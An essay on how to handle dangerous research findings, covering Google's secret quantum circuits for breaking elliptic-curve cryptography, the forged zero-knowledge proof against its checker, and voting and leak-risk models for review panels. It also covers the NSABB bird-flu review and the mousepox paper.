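At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum attack on these currencies would need either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack, which is about a twentieth of the number estimated earlier. If the machine did half the work in advance, it could find a Bitcoin user's private key about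 nine minutes after receiving the public key.

The team, mostly from Google, did not publish the circuits. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, had wanted to publish it as usual but met pushback (Gidney 2026, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*). He put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at more than 10% but no more than 50%. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography in time, and details of the attack could help attackers more than defenders. The team compromised by publishing the computing resources the circuits need, with a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed.

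Babbush and colleagues argued for publishing the computing resources an attack would need, because people who believed it needed a much larger machine might put off the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They also warned that an unsupported estimate could do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. The team argued that withholding the circuits was consistent with coordinated disclosure, in which publication often waits longer for flaws that are hard to fix. Babbush and Neven (2026) added in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to adopt the same approach.

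### What the proof covered

The proof covered one step of the attack, point addition, which accounts for most of the computation. It showed that each of two secret circuits stayed within stated limits and gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates for the other.

Readers could use these limits to work out how many gates the whole attack needs. The attack repeats point addition 28 times, and each repetition needs about 200,000 gates for table lookups in addition to those for the point addition itself. For the first circuit, 28 × (2.7 million + 0.2 million) is about 81 million gates, under the published figure of 90 million.

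Google's program generated the test inputs by hashing the circuit, an application of Fiat and Shamir's idea. The team therefore couldn't pick easy tests, and any change to the circuit would have produced a new set. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of all inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99<sup>9,024</sup>, or less than one in 10<sup>39</sup>. This chance has to be tiny because a cheat could keep altering a faulty circuit in private until one version happened to pass. Occasional errors don't matter much to an attacker because, according to Babbush and colleagues, if 1% of the points are wrong, the attack fails at most 1% of the time.

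The team also published a hash of each circuit, so if Google ever releases the circuits, anyone can confirm that they are the ones the team tested. The hashes changed between the first and second versions of the paper, although the circuits did not, because the team switched from hashing each circuit as the program stored it in memory to hashing the file.

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that the proof did not cover the full attack. The firm wanted a formal account of how small errors in point addition would build up over 28 repetitions. It adds that the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits assumes engineers can keep error rates low in a machine far larger than any that exists. More broadly, Symbolic Software objected that outsiders could only check a claim that Google had chosen. With access to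 the circuits, they could have looked for mistakes or improvements. The firm trusted Google's team but worried about less scrupulous people invoking the same precedent.

Even so, the firm found the proof convincing enough to immediately advise all its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography. Moving too early would mean some unneeded engineering work, a smaller loss than the permanent exposure of keys and data that could result from moving too late.

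### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that could not have run on any quantum computer, and Google's original checking software accepted the proof. The circuit appeared better than both of Google's because it used fewer qubits (1,164) and no Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found bugs in Google's program and built an input to exploit them.

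The program counted the secret circuit's gates as it simulated them. It did not check that every instruction was one of the 18 valid kinds, probably because extra checks would have meant more computation to generate the proof. Ryan found that the program would carry out certain invalid instructions without counting them. It therefore counted none of the nearly six million Toffoli operations that the forged circuit performed.

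A second bug made the circuit much easier to build. Quantum operations must be reversible, so a circuit can't wipe a qubit to reuse it. Google's program let an instruction use the same qubit as both input and output, which effectively wiped it. Ryan could therefore design the circuit with ordinary computer logic.

Google repaired the program, and its scientific claims stood. The underlying cryptography had correctly shown that some secret input satisfied the program, but the program accepted inputs it should have rejected. This forgery was easy to spot because it claimed a count of zero. Ryan could have chosen any figure, though, and a forged 10% improvement would have looked like ordinary progress.

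Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs require people to trust programming languages, compilers and proof systems instead of scientific experts. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for generating proofs. A hazard panel that relied on such proofs would also need outsiders to inspect its checking programs, but for many hazards the program itself would reveal too much, as the dam engineer's simulation would.

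Babbush and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the proof system. It relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge a proof even if the program had no bugs.

### How the circuits came out

On June 1, 2026, 63 days after Google's paper, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that nearly matched Google's (Ivezic, 2026, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). The circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's limits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates (Schrottenloher, 2026, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*). Schrottenloher also released the complete design and code.

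Gidney had expected something like this within the year. Gidney wrote that "to keep one secret, you have to keep another," because quantum circuits for different purposes share the same parts. The part of point addition that uses the most resources is a multiplication. Four months before the March paper, Google researchers had published a more compact way to multiply, for an unrelated algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could work out the main idea. To protect the circuits, Google would have had to hold back the earlier paper too, or at least notice the connection before publishing it.

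The March paper also helped Schrottenloher. To explain what the proof meant, Babbush and colleagues had to describe the attack's overall structure. They acknowledged that their statement revealed two features of the design, but considered these unsurprising because other recent work shared them. Schrottenloher adopted the same structure, so he could concentrate on the multiplication, and he had Google's figures as a target.

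*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that soon went further. More than 100 participants, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the qubits and gates needed for point addition. A program checked each entry, and participants could build on one another's work. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. It fell from 10.75 billion at the start to about 1.5 billion by July 26, about half the 2.99 billion for Google's second circuit.

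That comparison makes the competition's result look better than it is, because its task was somewhat easier. The circuit received one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas in a real attack the quantum computer has to select that point. Long and colleagues therefore built an adapted version that can select the point, and it was still below Google's limits.

| Point-addition circuit | Date (2026) | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
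|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | March | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | March | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, best competition score | July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted version | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

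Google's rows are upper limits, and its actual circuits may need fewer resources. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), which presents another improved design, includes this caveat about its own comparison. As long as Google keeps its circuits secret, outsiders can't be sure that their own are better. But they have certainly beaten the figures Google proved, and their designs have kept improving. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported on a circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's gate limit.

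### Whether the delay was worth it

Gidney came to think that secrecy was the wrong choice, and wrote, "We should just publish openly." One of Gidney's reasons is that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Google's paper led directly to the competition. Bischoff, in the *Scientific American* article *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, also judged that the secrecy backfired.

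Knowing that a solution exists can also be much of the help someone needs to find it. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and a zero-knowledge proof makes it worse than a rumour would because it removes any doubt that the solution exists. Gidney's last objection was that criminals or governments could learn from the proof whom to threaten for the answer. An anonymous reporter would be safer from such threats, but only while she remained anonymous.

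The 63-day delay was also short compared with the time defenders need. Google's own target for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2029, so the delay covered very little of the period in which the circuits might be dangerous. No machine could have run the circuits during the delay.

Google still had reasonable grounds for withholding the circuits. Defenders deciding when to replace their cryptography needed to know what resources an attack would require, which they learned in March, and most of them had no use for the circuits themselves. Google could also still publish the circuits later, whereas publishing them could not be undone. This was a hard case for secrecy because the main idea was already in print. A finding that depended on an unpublished experiment might stay hidden for longer, and if attackers could use it at once, even two months of secrecy would be valuable. Gidney doubts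 that the circuits would have stayed secret for long in any case.

The timing gives Gidney some support. The multiplication method had been public for four months before Google's announcement, and nobody else had published comparable circuits. Schrottenloher did so two months after the announcement. One case can't show that the announcement was the cause, and other groups were already working on the problem, but a panel should not assume that a publicly announced finding will stay hidden for as long as an unannounced one.

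Open publication would also have made the estimates easier to trust. After the forgery, readers had to rely on Google's repaired program. They could run and test Schrottenloher's circuits themselves, and Ivezic, a consultant on quantum risks, wrote that there was no longer a gap between the claim and the evidence. Trail of Bits similarly argued that a proof can show that a patch for an ordinary software flaw is urgent, but defenders still benefit from eventually seeing the technical details.

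The secrecy seems to have gained Google very little, but the warning was useful. Other companies have not settled on Google's method. When Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, they offered neither a hash nor a proof.

Much of the trouble came from publishing the proof, which Google had to do to persuade a large and sceptical cryptocurrency community. The dam engineer has to persuade only a few people, so if she could produce a proof at all, she could send it privately to the panel without starting a public competition to find the flaw. The panel would then know that her narrower claim about the simulation was true, but it would still need people who understand dams to judge whether the real ones are in danger.

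## How private review panels decide, and how large they should be

Once a panel believes the engineer's report, it has to decide whether to warn the dam owners, publish a general warning, release the whole finding or tell nobody. The engineer could make that choice herself. The main argument for leaving it to a group is statistical, and it holds even if she is as sensible as anyone on the panel.

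### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five people know about a flaw, all of them want what is best for everyone, and any of them could publish it. If publication would do more harm than good, one person who thinks otherwise is enough to cause the harm. The more people who know, the more likely it is that one of them is too optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and compared it with an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

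In their model, releasing the finding has a true value, which is positive if release would help on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody can see this value, so each person estimates it with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the finding if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is -1, a person wrongly releases the finding only when their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five people avoid this mistake is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the finding gets out about 58% of the time. With four people, it gets out about 50% of the time.

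Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards release. The average of the five estimates would be a good guide, but the highest one determines whether the information is released.

Bostrom and colleagues give real examples. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later decided that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. Bostrom and colleagues don't decide whether either disclosure was a mistake.

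### Choosing a voting rule

A vote prevents the most optimistic person from releasing the finding alone. If three of the five must agree to release it, the chance of wrongly releasing it falls from 58% to 3%, because three people would have to make a large mistake in the same direction.

A panel can also be too cautious. Suppose release has a true value of +1, perhaps because publicity would get the dams repaired. If all five members must agree, a single pessimist can block it, which happens 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution.

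The same arithmetic gives the results for every voting rule on a panel of five.

| Votes needed to release | Chance of releasing a harmful finding (value -1) | Chance of withholding a useful one (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

A simple majority makes sense if wrongly publishing a finding is as bad as wrongly withholding it. With a catastrophic finding, wrongly publishing is usually worse because publication can't be undone, which favours requiring four votes to publish. Delay can also do harm, since a dam might fail before its owner knows of the danger, so the panel could let a simple majority approve a private warning to the owners.

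A panel vote only works if the members who lose it accept the result. Anyone who has read the report can still publish it alone, and if all five members act on their own judgement, the chance of a wrongful release goes back up to 58%. Bostrom and colleagues describe the attitude they want as "comply in action, defy in thought". A panel should therefore look for members who have good judgement and have accepted decisions they disagreed with.

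Other people may have found the same flaw and kept quiet about it without the engineer knowing. They can't hold a vote, but each can still allow for the curse by releasing only if the benefit looks large. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold for a case in which the true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should release only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. Even an arbitrary rule would help. If everyone agreed that only the tallest of them could decide, the error rate would fall from 58% to 16%, the same as for one person.

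One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disputes the usual lesson of the curse and notes that people tend to bring it up to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra recklessness did them good, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured Ellsberg.

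Ellsberg's case is a warning that a hazard panel answering to the dam owners could use the unilateralist's curse as an excuse to bury an embarrassing report. But Ellsberg was exposing what a government had concealed, so publication was the remedy, whereas publishing the dam flaw would put the people downstream at risk.

### When members make the same mistake

The 3% figure assumes that members' errors are independent. In practice, members read the same report, hear the same briefing and may have trained in the same departments.

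Suppose that half of the variance in each member's error comes from a source they all share, such as a misleading briefing. Each member alone is still wrong 16% of the time, but a majority of five now wrongly releases the finding 11% of the time, instead of the 3% expected if their errors were independent. Even a panel of thousands would be wrong about 8% of the time, because adding people averages out only the errors they don't share. If the errors were entirely shared, a panel of five would be wrong 16% of the time, the same as a single member.

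A fifth dam engineer from the same university therefore adds less than someone from another field who can follow the argument. The panel can also preserve its members' independence by asking them to write down their judgements before discussing the report, and by getting two specialist opinions separately.

### Every member can leak

Adding members makes a panel's vote more reliable but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking the finding. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with one member (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>), 45% with three (1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>), 64% with five and 91% with twelve.

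The next table compares these figures with the chance of a wrong majority vote, assuming members' errors are independent. A panel of twelve needs seven votes for a majority. The last column shows the results if members are ten times as careful.

| Members | Majority releases a harmful finding | Leak within ten years (2% per member per year) | Leak within ten years (0.2% per member per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
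| 1 | 16% | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 45% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 64% | 10% |
| 7 | 1% | 76% | 13% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 91% | 21% |

If a leak would be about as bad as a wrongful release, adding the two risks gives a rough comparison of panels. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking per year, one person does best, with a total risk of 34% against 52% for a panel of three. At 0.2%, panels of three and five tie at about 13%, and a panel of seven does slightly worse. The right size therefore depends mostly on how well people keep secrets, and the 2% is only an assumption. When members tend to make the same errors, extra members contribute less, which favours smaller panels. Better security matters more than panel size or shared errors. Cutting each member's yearly risk from 2% to 0.2% lowers a five-member panel's chance of a leak from 64% to 10%, which no change in size could do.

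These figures also assume that the same people stay on the panel. If all five members leave after five years and the panel briefs five successors, ten people will know the secret. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of a leak within the decade rises from 64% to 78%. Panels should therefore not automatically give new members access to old files.

The panel can also divide what its members know. Two of the five might read the engineer's calculation while the other three read a summary of how many people are in danger, how strong the evidence is and how long repairs would take. This lowers the chance that the calculation leaks within ten years from 64% to 33%. But three members now vote based on two people's reading of the calculation, so they would share any mistake those two make. And if the summary mentions dams, all five still know the idea hazard. Dividing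 knowledge therefore works best when the danger lies in the details, and the panel has to limit the number of readers when the bare idea is dangerous.

### How a US board reviewed two bird flu papers

The best-documented review of this kind was conducted by the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on legitimate biological research that someone could misuse. In late 2011 the board considered two unpublished papers, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The results could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but someone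 might also use them to start a pandemic.

The idea was already public, because Fouchier had presented the work at a conference in Malta that September (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*), but the board could still try to protect the details. Its members spent hundreds of hours on the papers in closed meetings, according to *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), an account by a retired judge who served on the board. In December the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board could only advise, because it had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

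In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) led to a letter in which 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. The board met on March 29 and 30 and recommended, again unanimously, publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

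NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. New information about wild viruses had also made the results look more useful for surveillance, and withholding them could damage cooperation with the countries where H5N1 was circulating. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They doubted surveillance systems could make much use of it soon, and worried that it might draw attention away from more important mutations in nature.

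The board also had a practical reason to change its recommendation. Its first recommendation had included a secure way to send the withheld details to people who needed them. According to Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, no good international mechanism existed and no agency was willing to take the job on. That is one member's account, but it fits the board's own report, in which both sides called the need for such a mechanism critical. Some members may therefore have changed their votes without changing their minds about the danger. If a panel can't share a finding selectively, it may have to either publish it in full or withhold it even from people who need it.

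The votes also illustrate the earlier arithmetic. After two days of shared evidence and discussion, six of the 18 members still disagreed with the rest. The other 12 votes were enough to favour publication by a simple majority, but a rule requiring three-quarters, or 14 votes, would have blocked it. The unanimous vote in December was weaker evidence than it looked, because the members had all relied on the same manuscripts. When the authors clarified their results, at least two-thirds of the board changed position together.

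### Who set the agenda

Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that, two weeks after the March meeting, an anonymous source sent *Nature* a leaked letter by Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters. Osterholm accused officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research and organised the meeting, of choosing an agenda and speakers that would lead the board to approve publication. The details come from CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by Osterholm's own research centre. Osterholm complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research, so the board's decision would affect them. He also called the classified security briefing "useless" because it ignored scientists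 who might try to repeat the work without proper precautions.

Amy Patterson, an NIH official, rejected these charges (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). She said that members had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting, that Osterholm had not commented on it, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She added that the government had chosen the board's experts for their impartiality and that the board had discussed at length whether the papers would enable misuse.

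The two letters don't show whether a different agenda would have changed the result, though the vote would have been tied if three members had switched sides. Whatever anyone's motives, the arrangement was a problem because NIH had a stake in the research it had funded, and its staff chose whom the board would hear. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with an independent commission that had its own staff and budget, could call its own meetings, and limited a funding agency's role in discussing its own projects. Epstein notes that since 2013 US policy has sent certain high-risk research proposals to reviewers above the funding agency, partly to reduce conflicts of interest.

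Secrecy also made it hard for the board to defend itself. Ehrlich recalls leaks, some of them inaccurate, that members could not correct without breaking confidentiality. Osterholm was worried about dangerous information, but his letter complaining about procedure included some of it, and the letter became public. It revealed that Fouchier had told the closed meeting about a further, unpublished result. A panel should keep arguments about how it works in separate documents from the findings.

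### Finding experts without a stake

The dam engineer's panel would face the same conflict of interest. The people best able to judge her calculation probably work for dam owners, who would have to pay for repairs, or for contractors, who would profit from them.

A related problem, described by Bostrom and colleagues, is that people who think an activity is a bad idea tend not to acquire the skills it needs, so a vote among those who have the skills leans towards approval. For example, most virologists who alter flu viruses for a living already think the work is worth doing. The panel can question these experts without giving them a vote, and ask someone from a neighbouring field to judge their answers. For the dams, that might be a bridge engineer.

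The reporter knows the finding better than anyone, but she has a stake too. She may want credit for it, or may have become convinced that she is right. The NSABB met the researchers behind both papers and then voted without them, which seems a sensible model.

A panel with an expert in every relevant field soon becomes too large. The NSABB has 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from molecular biology to plant health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. If each member had a 2% chance of leaking a secret in any given year, a panel of 25 would almost certainly leak it within ten years. The members would also have few proposals to review. The US health department's review group for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, set up in 2017, had received only three by September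 2022, according to *High-Risk Research*, a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

A panel could instead have three permanent members and call in one or two specialists for each report. The permanent members would need to understand security, know whom to approach about a repair, and be able to estimate what an attacker could do with a finding. The specialists would judge whether the finding was correct.

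It is worth adding a reader to the panel to check whether a claimed danger is real. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who announced in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. Other laboratories later tested samples, and their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had limited how many groups could work on a treatment, and it was based partly on a mistake that an outside laboratory could have caught.

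### Sifting out cranks

Most reports to such a panel will probably be worthless. The commenter who warned that a bounty would attract cranks said that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk already gets many books of biblical prophecy in the post. The person who proposed the bounty suggested discouraging them by requiring scientific evidence and publishing examples of successful reports. A panel for information hazards could require evidence, but it couldn't publish successful reports because they would contain hazardous information.

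Someone therefore has to read every report before the panel does. Suppose that 500 reports arrive in a year and one of them describes a real danger. A screener who mistakenly passes on 1% of the worthless reports, and recognises the real one 90% of the time, sends the panel about six reports. The panel can manage that number, but there is a 10% chance that it never sees the real one. If two screeners independently read every report and either can pass it on, that chance falls to 1%, and the panel receives about eleven reports. Letting either screener act alone works well here because a report passed on by mistake takes up only an afternoon of the panel's time, whereas letting any one person decide to publish is dangerous.

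Screeners can assess a report without the dangerous details by asking what kind of evidence the reporter has, who could check it, and what would show that she was wrong. The engineer could answer that she has a calculation, that a structural engineer could check it in a week, and that a certain measurement would disprove it. Someone with a prophecy would struggle to answer the last question. A strange manner is a poor reason to reject a report, because a sane person who has kept a frightening secret for months may also write oddly.

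### A written procedure for withholding

A related problem is that AI safety researchers sometimes withhold results as information hazards, and without a procedure they could use the same justification to hide weak or embarrassing work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the AI researcher Keivan Navaie proposes that a committee approve each restriction. The committee would include at least the study's lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the field. A company could substitute its internal safety team for the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but the most important safety claims would still need a named external reviewer. When people will rely on a claim to justify deploying an AI system or to make a governance decision, Navaie requires a formal standing body that keeps minutes.

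The committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
3. whether editing the material, combining data or controlling access would reduce the danger
4. how much to release, on a four-level scale from full publication to delayed release
5. a date or event that will prompt the committee to reconsider

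The last part is particularly useful for the dams. The engineer had no date on which publication would be safe, but a panel could name an event, such as the last repair or the same idea appearing in print. Without such a condition, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent because nobody has a reason to reconsider it.

If any part of the form is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction, so openness is the default. That suits a laboratory that might abuse secrecy, but it would be risky for the dams, because the panel might need months to find a specialist who could complete the first two parts. A hazard panel should therefore keep a report secret while it works on the form, up to a time limit.

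After each decision, the committee publishes a log entry with the level of release, the date for reconsideration, the categories of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Outsiders can appeal against the restriction, the choice of members or a restriction that has run past its reconsideration date. At least half the members of the committee that reviews the appeal must be new to the case.

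An appeal corrects errors in the way the voting model suggests, since new members bring new judgements, but it also reveals the finding to more people. A committee of three needs at least two new members for an appeal, which brings the number who know to five. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking the finding each year, an early appeal raises the chance of a leak within ten years from 45% to 64%. A panel might therefore allow one appeal as of right, and later ones only when something has changed. Outsiders will also find it hard to argue that a restriction is too broad when they can't see what it covers. Their strongest grounds for appeal will be those visible in the log, such as a missed date or a member with an obvious conflict of interest.

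### Whether to name the members

Navaie wants committee members to sign each decision by name, because people whose reputations are at stake will reason more carefully and a challenger will know whom to hold responsible. An anonymous reporter can't sign, so someone else would have to take the lead researcher's place. Publishing the other names could also reveal the secret. If the log shows that a panel withheld a "structural calculation" and that one of the three signatures belongs to a dam specialist, an outsider can guess most of the idea hazard. A thief could also use the names to work out whose laptop to steal, and a government or an angry dam owner could use them to work out whom to pressure.

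Keeping the names secret creates political pressure to release them. In a letter to the US health secretary, Comer and Jordan (2021), two Republican members of Congress, demanded the names, titles and agencies of everyone on the government's review committee for potential pandemic pathogens within two weeks. They noted that two senior health officials, Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins, had already said they were willing to share the names. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made a milder recommendation, that the department publish information on the reviewers' composition and expertise. The department had still not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). That committee reviews funding proposals, which are less sensitive than a secret finding, but a panel whose members are secret should expect similar suspicion.

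Naming the people who reviewed a particular report can hint at its subject. A panel can avoid this by announcing its permanent members and a long list of possible specialists before any report arrives, and never saying who reviewed which report. If the list covers forty people in twenty fields, including a dam engineer doesn't suggest that someone has reported a risk to dams. The public can check the list for conflicts of interest and missing skills, although it can't check who was chosen for a given case.

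Individual responsibility then has to come later. Members can sign their votes and reasons in a sealed record, and the panel can publish a hash of the record. When the last dam is safe, the panel opens the record and the members answer for their decisions. If a finding can never become public, an independent inspector could read the record instead, but the panel would have to count the inspector as another person who might leak the finding.

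## How much to release, to whom and when

Suppose the panel is now convinced that the flaw in the dams is real. One reply to harsimony's question advised disclosing risks in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. Lewis and colleagues proposed essentially the same rule for dangerous biology, and tests for applying it.

They argue that both openness and secrecy can backfire, and so reject the usual picture of a scale running from one to the other. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that those powers thought such weapons were useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. But under secrecy, well-meaning people can stumble into a danger nobody told them about, and defenders can't prepare.

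Some invented figures for the dams show how the rule works. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone else finds the flaw and attacks. If the panel tells the owners, word may spread, doubling the yearly chance to 2%, but the owners finish repairs in five years. If it publishes the flaw, the yearly chance rises to 10%, and public pressure makes the owners finish in three.

| Choice | Yearly chance of attack before repair | Years until repaired | Chance of attack within 20 years | The same, if no repair is possible |
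|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 1% | never | 18% | 18% |
| Tell the owners | 2% | 5 | 10% | 33% |
| Publish | 10% | 3 | 27% | 88% |

Telling the owners is best here, even though it makes an attack more likely in each of the first five years. If publicity could get every dam repaired within a year, publishing would work about as well. If no repair were possible, telling anyone would only add risk. A real panel won't know these numbers, but it can ask how much each release would speed up the defence and how much it would help an attacker.

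### Tests for a dangerous finding

Lewis and colleagues estimate how much a finding would help an attacker by starting with what is already widely available. A finding is highly dangerous only if it adds a lot to that. Most attacks need several pieces of information, so a piece matters more when few others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. That piece may be a practical skill or a broadly useful technique rather than the result that caused alarm. For the dams, the locations are on any map and the drawings are in an archive, so the panel should most closely guard the engineer's calculation, which is the hardest piece to discover.

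How much to release also depends on who the attackers are. Only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, however much others know about it, while one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, they will probably find an easy idea themselves, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. But when there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may never think of even an easy idea on their own. Information is especially dangerous when it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or equipment.

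The danger also changes over time. A genetic sequence that nobody can use today becomes more dangerous if the machines for making DNA are about to get much cheaper, so a panel has to judge the hazard over the years ahead. When it isn't sure, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that this makes it very valuable to learn how large the hazard is. A panel that is split over the dams might therefore do better to pay for another week of analysis than to take a vote.

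Lewis and colleagues point out that nature could count as one of the bad actors in the dispute over the bird flu papers, because secrecy would "aid" a natural virus by making it harder to monitor.

### Mousepox: publishing the result

In 1998 a team led by Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw in Canberra was trying to engineer a virus that would sterilise mice, which periodically devastate Australian grain crops. They altered mousepox, which is harmless to people, and it unexpectedly killed the mice. By November they knew that the altered virus could also kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so a similar change might produce a form of smallpox that defeats the vaccine. The researchers did not know whether to publish (Cohen, 2002, *Designer Bugs*). They did so early in 2001, more than two years later.

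According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Others valued the paper as a warning. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, had led a study of engineered weapons for a group that advises the US government, and critics had dismissed the study's scenarios as futuristic. He told Cohen that a real example was needed and that the Australians had "done us a service". The paper showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and encouraged work on drugs. CIDRAP's *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* reports that a White House official later praised one such project for developing countermeasures safely in mice.

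The critics thought that instructions for altering a virus that kills 30% of the people it infects could only be dangerous. A spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, said that alerting scientists to what their discoveries could do was important, but that it also brought the possibilities to "the attention of the unscrupulous" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*).

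Another group at the same Australian institution argued that specialists could have predicted the result, so nobody should have done the experiment. If they were right, a well-staffed weapons programme would have learned little from the paper. So would most pox specialists, which weakens the case for publishing it as a warning. The people who learned most would have been those who would not have predicted the result themselves, including careless researchers and unskilled attackers.

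Press coverage made matters worse. Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper while talking to *New Scientist* about something else, and the magazine timed a story to coincide with publication. Jackson thought the story sensationalised the work and its link to weapons. Lewis and colleagues suggest that scientists can sometimes publish a result without pointing out how someone might misuse it, and count on most readers not to notice. Doing so here would have reduced the attention hazard, but it would also have defeated much of the purpose, because fewer people would have noticed the warning.

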